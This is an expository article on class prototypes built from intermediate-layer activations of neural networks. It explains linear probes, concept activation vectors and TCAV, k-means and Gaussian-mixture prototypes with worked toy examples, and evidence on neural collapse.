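# Class prototypes in the intermediate layers of neural networks: measuring, explaining and changing what a model does

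## Activations, classes and concept directions

A class prototype is a point, or a small set of points, that summarises how a neural network represents the members of one class. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of calculations called layers. A class is one of the categories the network sorts inputs into, such as zebra, melanoma or the digit zero. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each input, and researchers obtain a prototype by averaging or clustering the lists for one class. They use prototypes to measure how strongly a model depends on a property such as colour, to detect unusual inputs, to explain single predictions and to change what a model does.

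### From input to output

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) studied a small network that recognises handwritten digits with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Suppose a network of this shape receives a picture of a red zero from ColorMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which every training zero is red. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) used this set to study biased models.

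The network receives the picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. This produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of red. The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps by keeping one value from each small neighbourhood. The second convolutional layer repeats the procedure on these maps, so its filters can respond to combinations such as a closed curve. A fully connected layer then computes each of its values from all the values from the previous layer. The last layer produces ten scores called logits, one per digit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities,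 and the network predicts the digit with the highest probability.

The activation f_l(x) is the set of numbers that layer l produces for input x. The output layer produces the logits. The final hidden layer comes just before it and is here the first fully connected layer. Every layer between input and output is intermediate, including the convolutional layers and the final hidden layer. Papers are often imprecise about which layer they mean, and the difference matters. Gupta and colleagues worked at the last convolutional layer, which in this small network has a fully connected layer between it and the logits.

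A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, but most methods need a single vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, flatten the stack into a vector whose length is width times height times the number of maps. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, replace each map with its average. Averaging gives a much shorter vector but discards where in the picture a pattern occurred.

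Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. Take the sentence "The capital of France is". The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. In the description that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give, every layer then adds to these vectors without replacing them. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

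h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention carries information between positions, so information from "France" can reach the vector at "is". The MLP, a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The residual stream is the sum of the starting vectors and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the output layer turns the vector at the final position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a competent model gives "Paris" a high logit. An intermediate layer of a transformer therefore yields one vector per token, so a researcher who wants a single f_l(x) for the sentence has to choose a position, often the last token, or average over several.

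### Activation space

If a layer produces 500 numbers for each input, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Distances and angles in this space are defined the same way as in two dimensions.

Distance here means straight-line distance, so the points (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart. Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin and ignores length. It is 1 when the directions are the same, as they are for these two points, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Two activations can therefore be far apart and still have a cosine similarity of 1, so the choice of measure can change which inputs count as similar.

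A gradient lists one slope for each coordinate of an activation. Each slope is the rate at which another quantity, such as the logit for "zero", changes when that coordinate increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The directional derivative is the rate at which the logit changes per unit of distance for a small step in a given direction. It is the dot product of the gradient and a vector of length one in that direction, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4.

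### Linear probes, and the gap between readable and used

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. It computes softmax(W f_l(x) + b), and training adjusts only W and b, not the network's weights. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. If a probe on the second convolutional layer can tell red digits from green ones in pictures outside its training set, colour is linearly readable at that layer.

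A probe can read a digit's colour from the network's activations even if the network doesn't use colour to name the digit. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this problem to the fact that the model and the probe are trained separately, and the probe's training never involves the model's predictions. It describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained language models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. Probes can even read information from an untrained network. In Alain and Bengio's digit network, with its weights still random, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

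A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a baseline. Hewitt and Liang proposed one that both Belinkov and Barez et al. recommend. They train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A small difference suggests that the probe is memorising and that its success is weak evidence about the layer. The check helps establish whether information can be read from the layer, but not whether the network uses it.

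To test use, a researcher has to interfere with the model. Elazar and colleagues did so by deletion, in a method they call amnesic probing. If w is the direction that a probe has found, the deletion replaces the activation f with

f − (f · w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes whatever part of f lies along w. They repeated this with fresh probes to catch what remained, then let the language model carry on and measured how much worse it performed. High probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large drop in performance. On the other side, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at test sentences about subject-verb agreement. So models do use some readable properties, and the probe's accuracy alone cannot tell us which. Deletion has its own weakness, as Barez and colleagues point out: performance can hold up because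 the model keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere, and it can fall because the deletion damaged something else.

In *ICON decomposition*, for example, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to classify skin lesions on photographs that did not contain a certain artefact, the dark ring seen through a microscope lens. They then audited it on images where they had added the artefact, more and more often to melanomas. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total importance shared among 18 concepts and classes, although the network had not changed. Their own method divides the variation in a layer among all the concepts and classes at once. It detected the artefact in the early layers, as one would expect of something visible in the pictures, but attributed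 less than 1% to it in the last two. Because the artefact was missing from the training data, the network could not have learned it as a shortcut, though an unfamiliar dark ring might still disturb a prediction.

Some uses, such as monitoring for suspicious inputs, only require that the relevant information can be read from the layer, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues accept probes for this kind of early detection, but not as proof of what a model relies on.

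### Concepts as sets of examples

In most work on prototypes, a concept is a property that people can name, such as red or striped. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not people have a name for it. Kim and colleagues define a concept by collecting examples of it, such as pictures of striped things for "striped". The examples need not come from the model's training data or match any of its classes. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept, from an image search, to find that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tested when a network recognised dumbbells.

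Defining a concept by examples is convenient, but the examples may share more than the property the analyst has in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came top, presumably because the people in the CEO pictures wore suits. The method measures whatever separates the chosen examples from the others, regardless of how the analyst labels them.

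### Building a concept activation vector

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activation space that separates examples of a concept from other examples. To build one, Kim and colleagues collect a set of concept examples and a set of contrast examples, usually random images, run both through the network, and record the activations f_l(x) at the chosen layer. They then fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The CAV for concept C, written v_C, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points toward the concept side.

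As described so far, a CAV is the weight vector of a linear probe, which can be a support vector machine or a logistic regression. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe a simpler method that trains no classifier and instead subtracts the mean activation of the contrast examples from the mean activation of the concept examples. They cite a measured speed-up of about 46 times and a report that the resulting vectors are also better.

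### From direction to sensitivity: TCAV

What Kim and colleagues added to the probe is a test of how the rest of the network responds. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Let g_k be the part of the network above layer l, which takes an activation and returns the logit for class k. The concept sensitivity of input x is the directional derivative of that logit along the CAV:

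S(x) = ∇g_k(f_l(x)) · v_C.

If S(x) is positive, nudging the activation of this zebra photograph towards "striped" raises the logit for "zebra". If it is negative, the nudge lowers it. The TCAV score summarises a whole class as the share of its inputs with positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of inputs x in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k).

Only the sign of each value counts, so 80 positive values among 100 zebra photographs give a score of 0.8, however large or small the values are. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes nearly all members of the class towards that class, a score near 0 means that it pushes nearly all of them away from the class, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

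Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different contrast examples, and keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" in zebras. The repetition is necessary because, as Wenkmann and Garreau warn, one run may give 0.7 and the next 0.5 for the same model and concept. They show that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N with the number of contrast examples, N, but that the score can stay unstable however large N becomes, because sensitivities close to zero change sign at the slightest change in the CAV. Averaging the score over several runs reduces this instability.

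It is harder to settle whether TCAV detects that a network uses a concept, and not just that the concept can be read from its activations. Kim and colleagues found evidence that it does. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then used accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how far each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores tracked this closely. However, the two CAV-based scores that Rane and colleagues tested stayed high for a microscope artefact that was absent from their network's training data. The two results are compatible. If most of the artefact examples are also melanomas, the direction that separates them from other images will point partly towards "melanoma", so moving activations along it will raise the melanoma logit even if the network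 doesn't use the artefact. The derivative shows how the logit responds to a direction, but that direction comes from a probe and may mix the concept with others.

### What to measure against inside the network

TCAV can take its direction from any layer, but it always measures the effect at the output, on the logit of a class. Gupta and colleagues start from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The red zero is labelled "zero", so its loss is small when the model gives "zero" a high probability. Replacing the logit with the loss in the formula for S(x) gives a sensitivity that training can act on, though it is still a sensitivity of the output. The sign is reversed because a higher logit for the right class means a lower loss.

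Gupta and colleagues wanted to correct models at the layer where a concept is strongest, which may be well before the output, so they needed to measure an effect inside the network. Sensitivity at the output can be measured against a loss, because the output has a label. An intermediate layer has no label from which to compute a loss, since no dataset gives, for example, the correct activation for a red zero at the second convolutional layer. Alain and Bengio observe that the training loss acts directly only on the last layer, and that any neat separation of classes in earlier layers is a by-product. Gupta and colleagues therefore used class prototypes to measure sensitivity at intermediate layers.

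## What a class prototype is and how clustering produces one

Gupta and colleagues build their class prototypes from centroids, which are the averages of clusters of activations. Other researchers use the word "prototype" for the average of a whole class, a component of a Gaussian mixture, a real training example, or a vector that the network learns. A small invented class shows how these differ. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers for each input, and the six members of a class have the activations

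(1, 0), (1, 2), (3, 0), (3, 2), (8, 4), (8, 6).

The four points on the left form a square, and the two on the right form a pair.

### The class mean

The simplest prototype is the average of all the activations in the class. For a class with N members it is

μ = (1/N) Σ f_l(x),

where the sum runs over the members. For the toy class it is (24/6, 14/6), or about (4, 2.33). Snell and colleagues (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use this form to recognise new categories from a handful of labelled examples. Their network assigns a new input to the class with the nearest mean. No other single point has a smaller total squared distance to the members. As they note, the mean is also the best single representative under a wider family of distance measures, which includes the Mahalanobis distance (a distance that allows for the spread of the data).

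The best single point can still be a poor summary. If the group on the right also had four members, in a square around (8, 5), the class mean would be (5, 3). That is more than 2 units from the nearest member, although every member is 1.4 units from the centre of its own square. An input with the activation (5, 3) would then look typical of the class even though it resembles none of the members. Real classes do split into groups like this. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found separate groups for flamingos photographed from different distances and angles, and for different types of hen.

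### K-means, step by step

K-means divides a set of points into K clusters and represents each one by its centroid. To obtain class prototypes, a researcher runs it separately on the activations of each class. It looks for clusters S_1, …, S_K and centroids P_1, …, P_K that make the total squared distance small:

J = Σ_k Σ_{x in S_k} ‖f_l(x) − P_k‖².

In this example, K = 2 and the first provisional centroids are (1, 0) and (3, 0). They are a poor choice because both lie in the left-hand square.

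1. Assign every point to its nearest centroid. The points (1, 0) and (1, 2) go to the centroid at (1, 0). The other four, including the pair on the right, go to (3, 0).
2. Move each centroid to the average of its points. The centroids are now (1, 1) and (5.5, 3), and J is 47.
3. Assign the points again. Both (3, 0) and (3, 2) are now closer to (1, 1). For (3, 2), the squared distances are 5 and 7.25.
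4. Move the centroids again, to (2, 1) and (8, 5). J falls to 10.
5. Assign the points once more. None of them changes cluster, so the procedure stops.

Neither assigning points nor moving centroids can increase J, so k-means always stops. For comparison, J is 79.3 when the class mean alone represents all six points.

The average of the two centroids is (5, 3), but the class mean is (4, 2.33). They differ because (2, 1) represents four members and (8, 5) only two. Weighting each centroid by the size of its cluster recovers the class mean:

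(4 × (2, 1) + 2 × (8, 5)) / 6 = (4, 2.33).

A list of centroids doesn't show how many members each cluster has. The prototype loss L_p in Gupta and colleagues' work averages the squared distances from an activation to all K centroids of its class with equal weight, so a cluster of ten images has as much influence on the loss as a cluster of a thousand.

### Gaussian mixtures, real examples and learned vectors

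A Gaussian mixture describes a class as several overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre, shape and share of the members. Dreyer and colleagues write the probability density of class k at a point v as

p(v) = Σ_i λ_i N(v; μ_i, Σ_i), with λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1.

Here λ_i is the weight of component i, μ_i its mean and Σ_i its covariance matrix, which records how far the cloud extends in each direction. For vectors of n numbers, each component has the density

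N(v; μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−n/2) det(Σ)^(−1/2) exp(−½ (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)).

Each component of a mixture model supplies one prototype, which has a mean and a covariance matrix. While k-means puts every point in exactly one cluster, a mixture can give a point between two clusters a probability of belonging to each. Dreyer and colleagues fit their mixtures to relevance scores rather than activations. These scores estimate how much each neuron contributed to the class score.

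Estimating a covariance matrix takes a lot of data. A mixture fitted to the toy class would have weights close to 2/3 and 1/3 and means close to the two centroids. The square has a variance of 1 in both directions, but the pair has no horizontal variance, so its det(Σ) is zero and the formula breaks down. Software usually avoids this by adding a small constant to every variance. Large layers have a milder form of this problem. If a layer produces 512 numbers, each covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and the ImageNet photograph collection has only about 1,300 training pictures per class. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their covariance estimates become unstable when data are scarce, but their mixtures still did better than k-means at sorting new images among related classes and at detecting outliers.

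A centroid is a list of numbers, and nobody can look at it as they would at a picture. Researchers therefore often display the real example nearest to it,

x* = argmin_x ‖f_l(x) − P‖,

where x ranges over the members of the class. The toy class shows two risks. The member nearest to the class mean is (3, 2), and a picture of it would give no hint of the pair on the right. Around the centroid (2, 1), all four members of the square are equally near, so the choice of picture is arbitrary, and a viewer may mistake the peculiarities of one example for features of the group.

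A network can also learn its prototypes during training, adjusting their coordinates along with its weights. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, did this with a language model that detects propaganda. For prototypes p_1, …, p_m and encoded training sentences x_1, …, x_n, they added two terms to the classification loss:

(1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − x_i‖² and (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − p_j‖².

The term with 1/m keeps every prototype close to at least one sentence, and the term with 1/n keeps every sentence close to at least one prototype. If the activations stayed fixed, the term with 1/n would be the k-means objective J divided by the number of sentences. But training also moves the activations, and the classification loss favours positions that separate the classes, so a learned prototype need not be the average of any group of activations. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar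 Concepts* (2022) examined the prototypes that an earlier image classifier had learned. They looked more like randomly chosen members of their classes than typical ones, and had features that most of the class lacked.

| Form of prototype | Result for the toy class | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean | (4, 2.33) | Hides separate groups |
| k-means centroids, K = 2 | (2, 1) and (8, 5) | Omit the size and spread of each cluster |
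| Gaussian mixture, two components | Nearly the same centres, with weights near 2/3 and 1/3 and a covariance matrix for each | Needs many examples |
| Real example nearest the class mean | (3, 2) | Shows the peculiarities of one member |
| Learned vector | Depends on the whole training process | May not be typical of the class |

### Prototypes and exemplars

The idea of a prototype comes from the psychology of concepts. Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, trace it to work by Posner and Keele in 1968 and Rosch in 1973. According to prototype theory, people store a summary of each category's central tendency and classify a new object by finding the summary that fits it best. Membership is then a matter of degree, so a robin can be a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The rival exemplar theory, which Nosofsky developed in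 the 1980s, holds that people store only individual labelled instances and compare new objects with them.

Machine learning uses both exemplar and prototype methods, and they can classify the same input differently. Suppose a second class has a single member at (5, 0), and a new input has the activation (3.4, 0). The nearest stored exemplar is (3, 0), only 0.4 away, so an exemplar method assigns the input to the toy class. A prototype method that uses the k-means centroids assigns it to the second class, because (5, 0) is 1.6 away and (2, 1) is 1.72 away. Exemplars preserve the edges of a class, but an exemplar method has to store every example and compare each new input with all of them. Prototypes need fewer comparisons. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that the two approaches are equivalent when each class has one example and the distance is Euclidean.

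On propaganda detection, Das and colleagues' prototype model scored 0.75 on a measure that combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. A method that looked up the nearest stored sentences scored 0.67. This is weak evidence for prototypes in general, because Das and colleagues also trained their model's encoder to gather sentences around the prototypes.

### Parts, directions and synthetic images

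A class prototype summarises whole inputs, but some methods use "prototype" for part of an image. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, compares patches of a picture with learned parts that are characteristic of each class, such as a bird's beak. Other methods cluster all the classes together. *Why Does It Look There?* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cuts the activations of a digit classifier into small patches and groups the patches from all ten digits into 32 clusters. Some of the resulting prototypes occur in 7, 1 and 9, so they describe recurring strokes rather than the members of one class.

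A CAV is a direction that depends on contrast examples, whereas a prototype is a location. A researcher can compute one kind of prototype, the class mean, from the class alone. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) adds that people specify a concept explicitly, while a prototype emerges from the data. The two are still related. Subtracting one centroid of the toy class from the other gives the direction (6, 4), and the simple CAV that Wenkmann and Garreau describe is also a difference between two means.

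Researchers also produce synthetic images by adjusting pixels to maximise the response of some part of a network. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, did this for single filters, and the same technique can maximise a class score. The resulting image shows an extreme for the class rather than summarising its members. If the toy network computed its class score by adding the two coordinates, the score would keep rising beyond (8, 6), so an optimiser would move away from the members of the class.

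### Choices that change the clusters

Minimising J can't identify the right number of clusters, because J keeps falling as K grows. For the toy class, the lowest possible values of J for K = 1 to 6 are 79.3, 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0. The large drop at K = 2 followed by small ones suggests two groups. Activations from real networks rarely show such a clear pattern, so researchers often choose K by how well the prototypes serve their purpose. Gupta and colleagues tried several values when correcting a colour bias in a digit classifier and got the highest accuracy with K = 7. Dreyer and colleagues found that using more prototypes made outliers easier to detect but made the prototypes less reproducible.

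The starting points also affect the result. With K = 3, k-means can stop at any of these three answers for the toy class:

- Starting from (1, 0), (3, 0) and (8, 4), it splits the square into left and right halves, with J = 6.
- Starting from (1, 0), (1, 2) and (8, 4), it splits the square into top and bottom halves, also with J = 6.
- Starting from (1, 0), (8, 4) and (8, 6), it keeps the square whole and splits the pair, with J = 8.

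The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest J. This eliminates the split with J = 8 but doesn't determine which of the other two to keep, because nothing in the data favors either.

A change of scale would decide between the two splits. If each point's second coordinate doubles, splitting the square into top and bottom gives J = 12 and splitting it into left and right gives J = 24. A neuron whose values vary widely can dominate a clustering in the same way, even if it has little to do with the class. Caron and colleagues therefore reduced their activations to 256 dimensions, rescaled them to have equal variance in every direction, and scaled each vector to length one. However, equalising the variance also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, and fixing the length makes (3, 4) and (6, 8) identical.

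The choice of layer determines what kind of similarity the clusters reflect. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, Liu and Arık (2020) clustered the activations of a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They clustered all the classes together, with 15 clusters at each of four depths, using a method that first trains an encoder to compress the activations. At the earliest depth, the clusters followed colour and outline, so a cat and a frog of similar shape and colour ended up together. At the deepest, the clusters were often subdivisions of a single class, such as horses whose bodies faced the same way. Prototypes may therefore describe the typical colours of a class if they come from an early layer, and its typical members if they come from a late one.

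Liu and Arık also measured how much information the clusters lose. They predicted each image's class from its cluster memberships alone with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the network. The predictions agreed with the network's on 92.3% of the test images. On a harder task with 20 broad classes, where the network's accuracy was only 59%, agreement fell to 61%.

### Checking stability

If prototypes describe a class rather than one particular sample of it, different samples should produce similar prototypes. Dreyer and colleagues tested this by computing five prototypes on each of several subsets of the data. Clusters are numbered arbitrarily, so prototype 1 from one subset may correspond to prototype 4 from another. They therefore paired prototypes across subsets with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching, and measured the cosine similarity of the matched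 prototypes.

In three networks, the average similarity was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the chosen relevance scores and about 0.99 for the largest activation in each feature map. Yet the activation prototypes assigned only 28% to 40% of new images to the correct class out of eight related animal classes, compared with 56% to 71% for the relevance prototypes. Stability is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that prototypes are informative. Vectors without negative numbers, such as the activations in many layers, can also have a high cosine similarity just because they point in broadly the same direction.

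### Outliers and backgrounds

A single unusual input can distort the clusters. Suppose the toy class gains a seventh member at (20, 5). With K = 2, J is lowest when the outlier has its own cluster, which merges the square and the pair into one cluster centred on (4, 2.33). If k-means starts from the old centroids (2, 1) and (8, 5), it instead stops with the outlier in the pair's cluster, whose centroid moves to (12, 5), more than 4 units from any member. Setting K = 3 restores the original centroids and adds one at (20, 5). But a method that gives the three centroids equal weight would then treat the class as centred on (10, 3.67), to the right of every ordinary member.

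Dreyer and colleagues found such a group of outliers in the ImageNet class "carton". Some pictures showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, one of them represented the cat pictures separately. They also found prototypes that came from wrong labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". Clustering within a class takes the labels as given, so mislabelled images can form a tight cluster.

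A cluster can also form around the background or another feature that accompanies the object. The most characteristic feature of the main carton prototype, for example, was a Chinese watermark across the whole picture. K-means can't detect this kind of mistake because it uses only distances. The clusters in the toy class would be exactly the same if its first coordinate measured background brightness. A stability check wouldn't help either, since a common watermark will appear in every large sample.

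The watermark cluster is unhelpful to someone looking for a typical carton but useful to someone studying how the network represents cartons. Because Dreyer and colleagues clustered relevance scores, they had evidence that the watermark contributed to the predictions. A cluster of plain activations, like a successful linear probe, is weaker evidence of what the network uses.

### Prototypes of a changing network

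Prototypes go out of date when training changes the network, because the same image then produces a different activation. Caron and colleagues faced this problem before Gupta and colleagues did, when they used clusters as training targets to train a network on ImageNet without human labels. They clustered the network's activations with k-means, used each image's cluster number as its label (a pseudo-label), trained the network to predict these labels, and repeated the clustering after every pass through the data. On a separate object recognition task, 10,000 clusters gave better results than 1,000, the number they had expected to work best because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Many images kept changing clusters throughout training, though this did no visible harm. The agreement between clusterings from successive passes never reached 0.8, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

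Caron and colleagues kept only the cluster numbers and discarded the centroids. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Prototypical Contrastive Learning of Unsupervised Representations*, kept the centroids as prototypes and trained the network to make each image's vector more similar to its own prototype than to other prototypes. They clustered the images three ways, into 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 groups, so that each image had both coarse and fine prototypes. To make the clusters more consistent, they clustered vectors from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a moving average of the original's. Neither method uses class labels, so a cluster may contain images from several classes.

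Caron and colleagues point out that a network trained only to reduce J could collapse by setting all its activations to zero, which would make every distance zero and erase all information about the inputs. Gupta and colleagues avoid this incentive by keeping the original classification loss and using the prototype loss only for the direction of its gradient, without trying to minimise it.

They also smooth the changes in their prototypes. After a certain number of training steps, they run k-means on the current activations of each class and update each centroid by

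P_new = (1 − a)P + aP_current,

where P is the old prototype, P_current is the newly computed centroid and a is a number between 0 and 1. They set a to 0.3. If the old prototype is (8, 5) and the new centroid is (10, 7), the updated prototype is

0.7 × (8, 5) + 0.3 × (10, 7) = (8.6, 5.6).

The prototype moves 30% of the way to the new centroid. If the centroid then stayed at (10, 7), about 17% of the original gap would remain after five updates. A small a limits how much one unusual clustering can move the prototype, but it also makes the prototype lag further behind the centroid when the network changes quickly.

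The formula works only if P and P_current describe the same cluster. If k-means numbered the toy clusters in the opposite order, the update would combine (8, 5) with (2, 1) and produce (6.2, 3.8), which lies between the two groups. Starting each new run of k-means from the old centroids makes this less likely, and the Hungarian algorithm can explicitly match the new clusters to the old ones. Gupta and colleagues' published procedure includes neither step.

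In their experiment on coloured digits, updating the prototypes had only a small effect, with accuracy on digits with reversed colours at 41.83% with updates and 40.02% when the initial prototypes stayed fixed. They don't report how much accuracy varied between runs for this comparison, but a closely related version of their method varied by about 1.4 points, so the 1.8-point difference could be largely chance. Their small network also needed only two or three passes through the data, which left the prototypes little time to go out of date.

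## Whether intermediate layers carry stronger concept signals than the output

Gupta and colleagues put their prototypes in an intermediate layer because they expect concept signals to be stronger there than at the output. "Stronger" can mean at least four things, and the layer that does best under one meaning can do worst under another.

### Four meanings of a strong signal

- Readability: a linear probe on the layer predicts the concept accurately for examples outside its training set.
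- Separation: members of the same class lie close together and far from other classes. One measure divides the variance within classes by the variance between class means, so a lower value means better separation.
- Influence: nudging the activation along the concept's direction changes a later result, such as a logit.
- Formation: the layer is the first to compute the concept, whereas later layers may only pass it on.

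A small invented network shows how these can differ. It classifies digits as zero or one, and the concept is "tilted", which is irrelevant to the label. Layer 1 computes one number for the digit and one for the tilt. Layer 2 multiplies the digit number by 3 and the tilt number by 0.1. The output, the logit for "zero", is 4 times layer 2's digit number plus 2 times its tilt number.

| Picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
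|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted zero | (1, 1) | (3, 0.1) | 12.2 |
| Upright zero | (1, −1) | (3, −0.1) | 11.8 |
| Tilted one | (−1, 1) | (−3, 0.1) | −11.8 |
| Upright one | (−1, −1) | (−3, −0.1) | −12.2 |

Tilt forms in layer 1, and a probe can read it perfectly at layers 1 and 2. At the output, no single threshold classifies more than three of the four pictures correctly. But the digits are best separated at the output, where the variance ratio is about 0.0003, compared with 0.001 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 1. Tilt has more influence at layer 2, where a nudge of length 1 along its coordinate changes the logit by 2, than at layer 1, where the same nudge changes it by only 0.2.

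That last difference is only one of scale. Turning an upright digit into a tilted one takes a step of 2 at layer 1 and a step of 0.2 at layer 2, and either step changes the logit by 0.4. So to compare influence across layers, a researcher has to scale the nudge to how much the activations normally vary along the concept. TCAV scores avoid this problem because they use only the sign of each derivative.

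### Reading without influence in a language model

In real models, too, how easily a concept can be read from activations can differ from how much it influences the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For each concept, they built the simple kind of CAV, by subtracting one mean activation from another. A prompt's concept score is the dot product of its last token's activation with the CAV.

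They then approximated each MLP with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This let them trace which features raised the concept score and which raised the logit of the next token. Removing about 190 features that mattered only for the toxicity score cut that score from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's most likely next token never changed. Removing about 350 features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and moved the toxicity score by less than 1.

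The division was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the score changed the next token in 25% of prompts. Some features affected both the score and the next token. Removing them lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of prompts.

The experiment shows that a direction can be easy to read while much of what produces it has little effect on the next word. The concept may still affect the output, since a removal can shift the probabilities considerably without changing which token is most likely, and toxicity could affect words later in the answer. The 100% figure is less surprising given that Palit and colleagues removed hundreds of features that they had selected for their effect on that token.

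### The argument for intermediate layers

The usual argument for intermediate layers is that training rewards a network only for its output, so the output needs to keep only what the task requires. According to this argument, the network discards properties irrelevant to the label in its late layers, so earlier layers retain more of them.

The claim about the output holds best for classifiers with few classes. If a network computes ten logits from a final hidden layer of 512 numbers, at least 502 independent directions in that layer have no effect on the logits, and any property that lies only along those directions is lost from the output. The language model Mistral 7B, in contrast, computes about 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe could in principle recover nearly everything in the final hidden layer from the logits. Studies of language models therefore usually compare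 intermediate layers with the final hidden layer instead of the output.

The training objective doesn't require a network to discard properties that are irrelevant to its output. A network could carry tilt to its final hidden layer, along a direction that the output ignores, without increasing its loss. Whether networks actually discard such properties is an empirical question. Networks can also lose information early. Convolutional networks, for example, begin to lose exact positions as soon as they shrink their feature maps.

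A layer can also retain information about a concept without making it readable to a linear probe. The input pixels contain all the information the network receives about a picture, but a linear probe can't read most concepts from them. The network has to compute a concept before it can discard it. The argument therefore predicts that readability will rise and then fall only for concepts that the network computes on the way to its answer but doesn't need for the answer itself.

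This excludes the case that matters most to Gupta and colleagues. In ColorMNIST, colour predicts the label perfectly, so training does not push the network to discard it. Such a shortcut may be as strong in the final hidden layer as in any other layer.

### Neural collapse and the tunnel effect

The best-known evidence that classifiers do discard irrelevant variation comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*. They went on training image classifiers after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. Across three network designs and seven datasets, the final hidden layer changed in the same way:

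- The members of each class converged on their class mean.
- The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and as far apart in angle as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them, measured from that centre, approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten digits.
- The weights of the output layer lined up with the class means, so that the network in effect chose the class with the nearest mean.

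Under complete collapse, a tilted zero and an upright zero would have the same activation in the final hidden layer, so no probe could tell them apart. The class mean would be a perfect prototype, and k-means could not split the class into distinct clusters. A researcher who wants several meaningful prototypes per class therefore needs a layer where collapse is incomplete. Real networks approach complete collapse on their training images but don't reach it, and activations for new images usually vary more.

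Collapse also occurs before the final hidden layer. *Feature Learning in Deep Classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) found that variation within classes shrinks relative to variation between them deeper into a trained network. The last convolutional layer may therefore already have lost some of the information a researcher hopes to find there.

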